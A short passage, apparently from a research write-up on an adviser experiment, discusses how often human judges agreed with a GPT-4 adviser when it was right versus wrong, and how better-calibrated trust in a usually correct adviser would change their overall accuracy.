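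These thresholds may be too high, because people would probably trust a usually correct adviser more. The judges in the GPT-4 sessions were right less often when the adviser was right (74%) than when it was wrong (87%). Such suspicion doesn't reduce overall accuracy if the adviser is wrong half the time, but it would reduce it substantially with a good model. Judges who knew that the adviser was right on 87% of cases would have reason to follow it more often. If they followed both right and wrong advice one percentage point more often, their accuracy would rise by about three quarters of a point.
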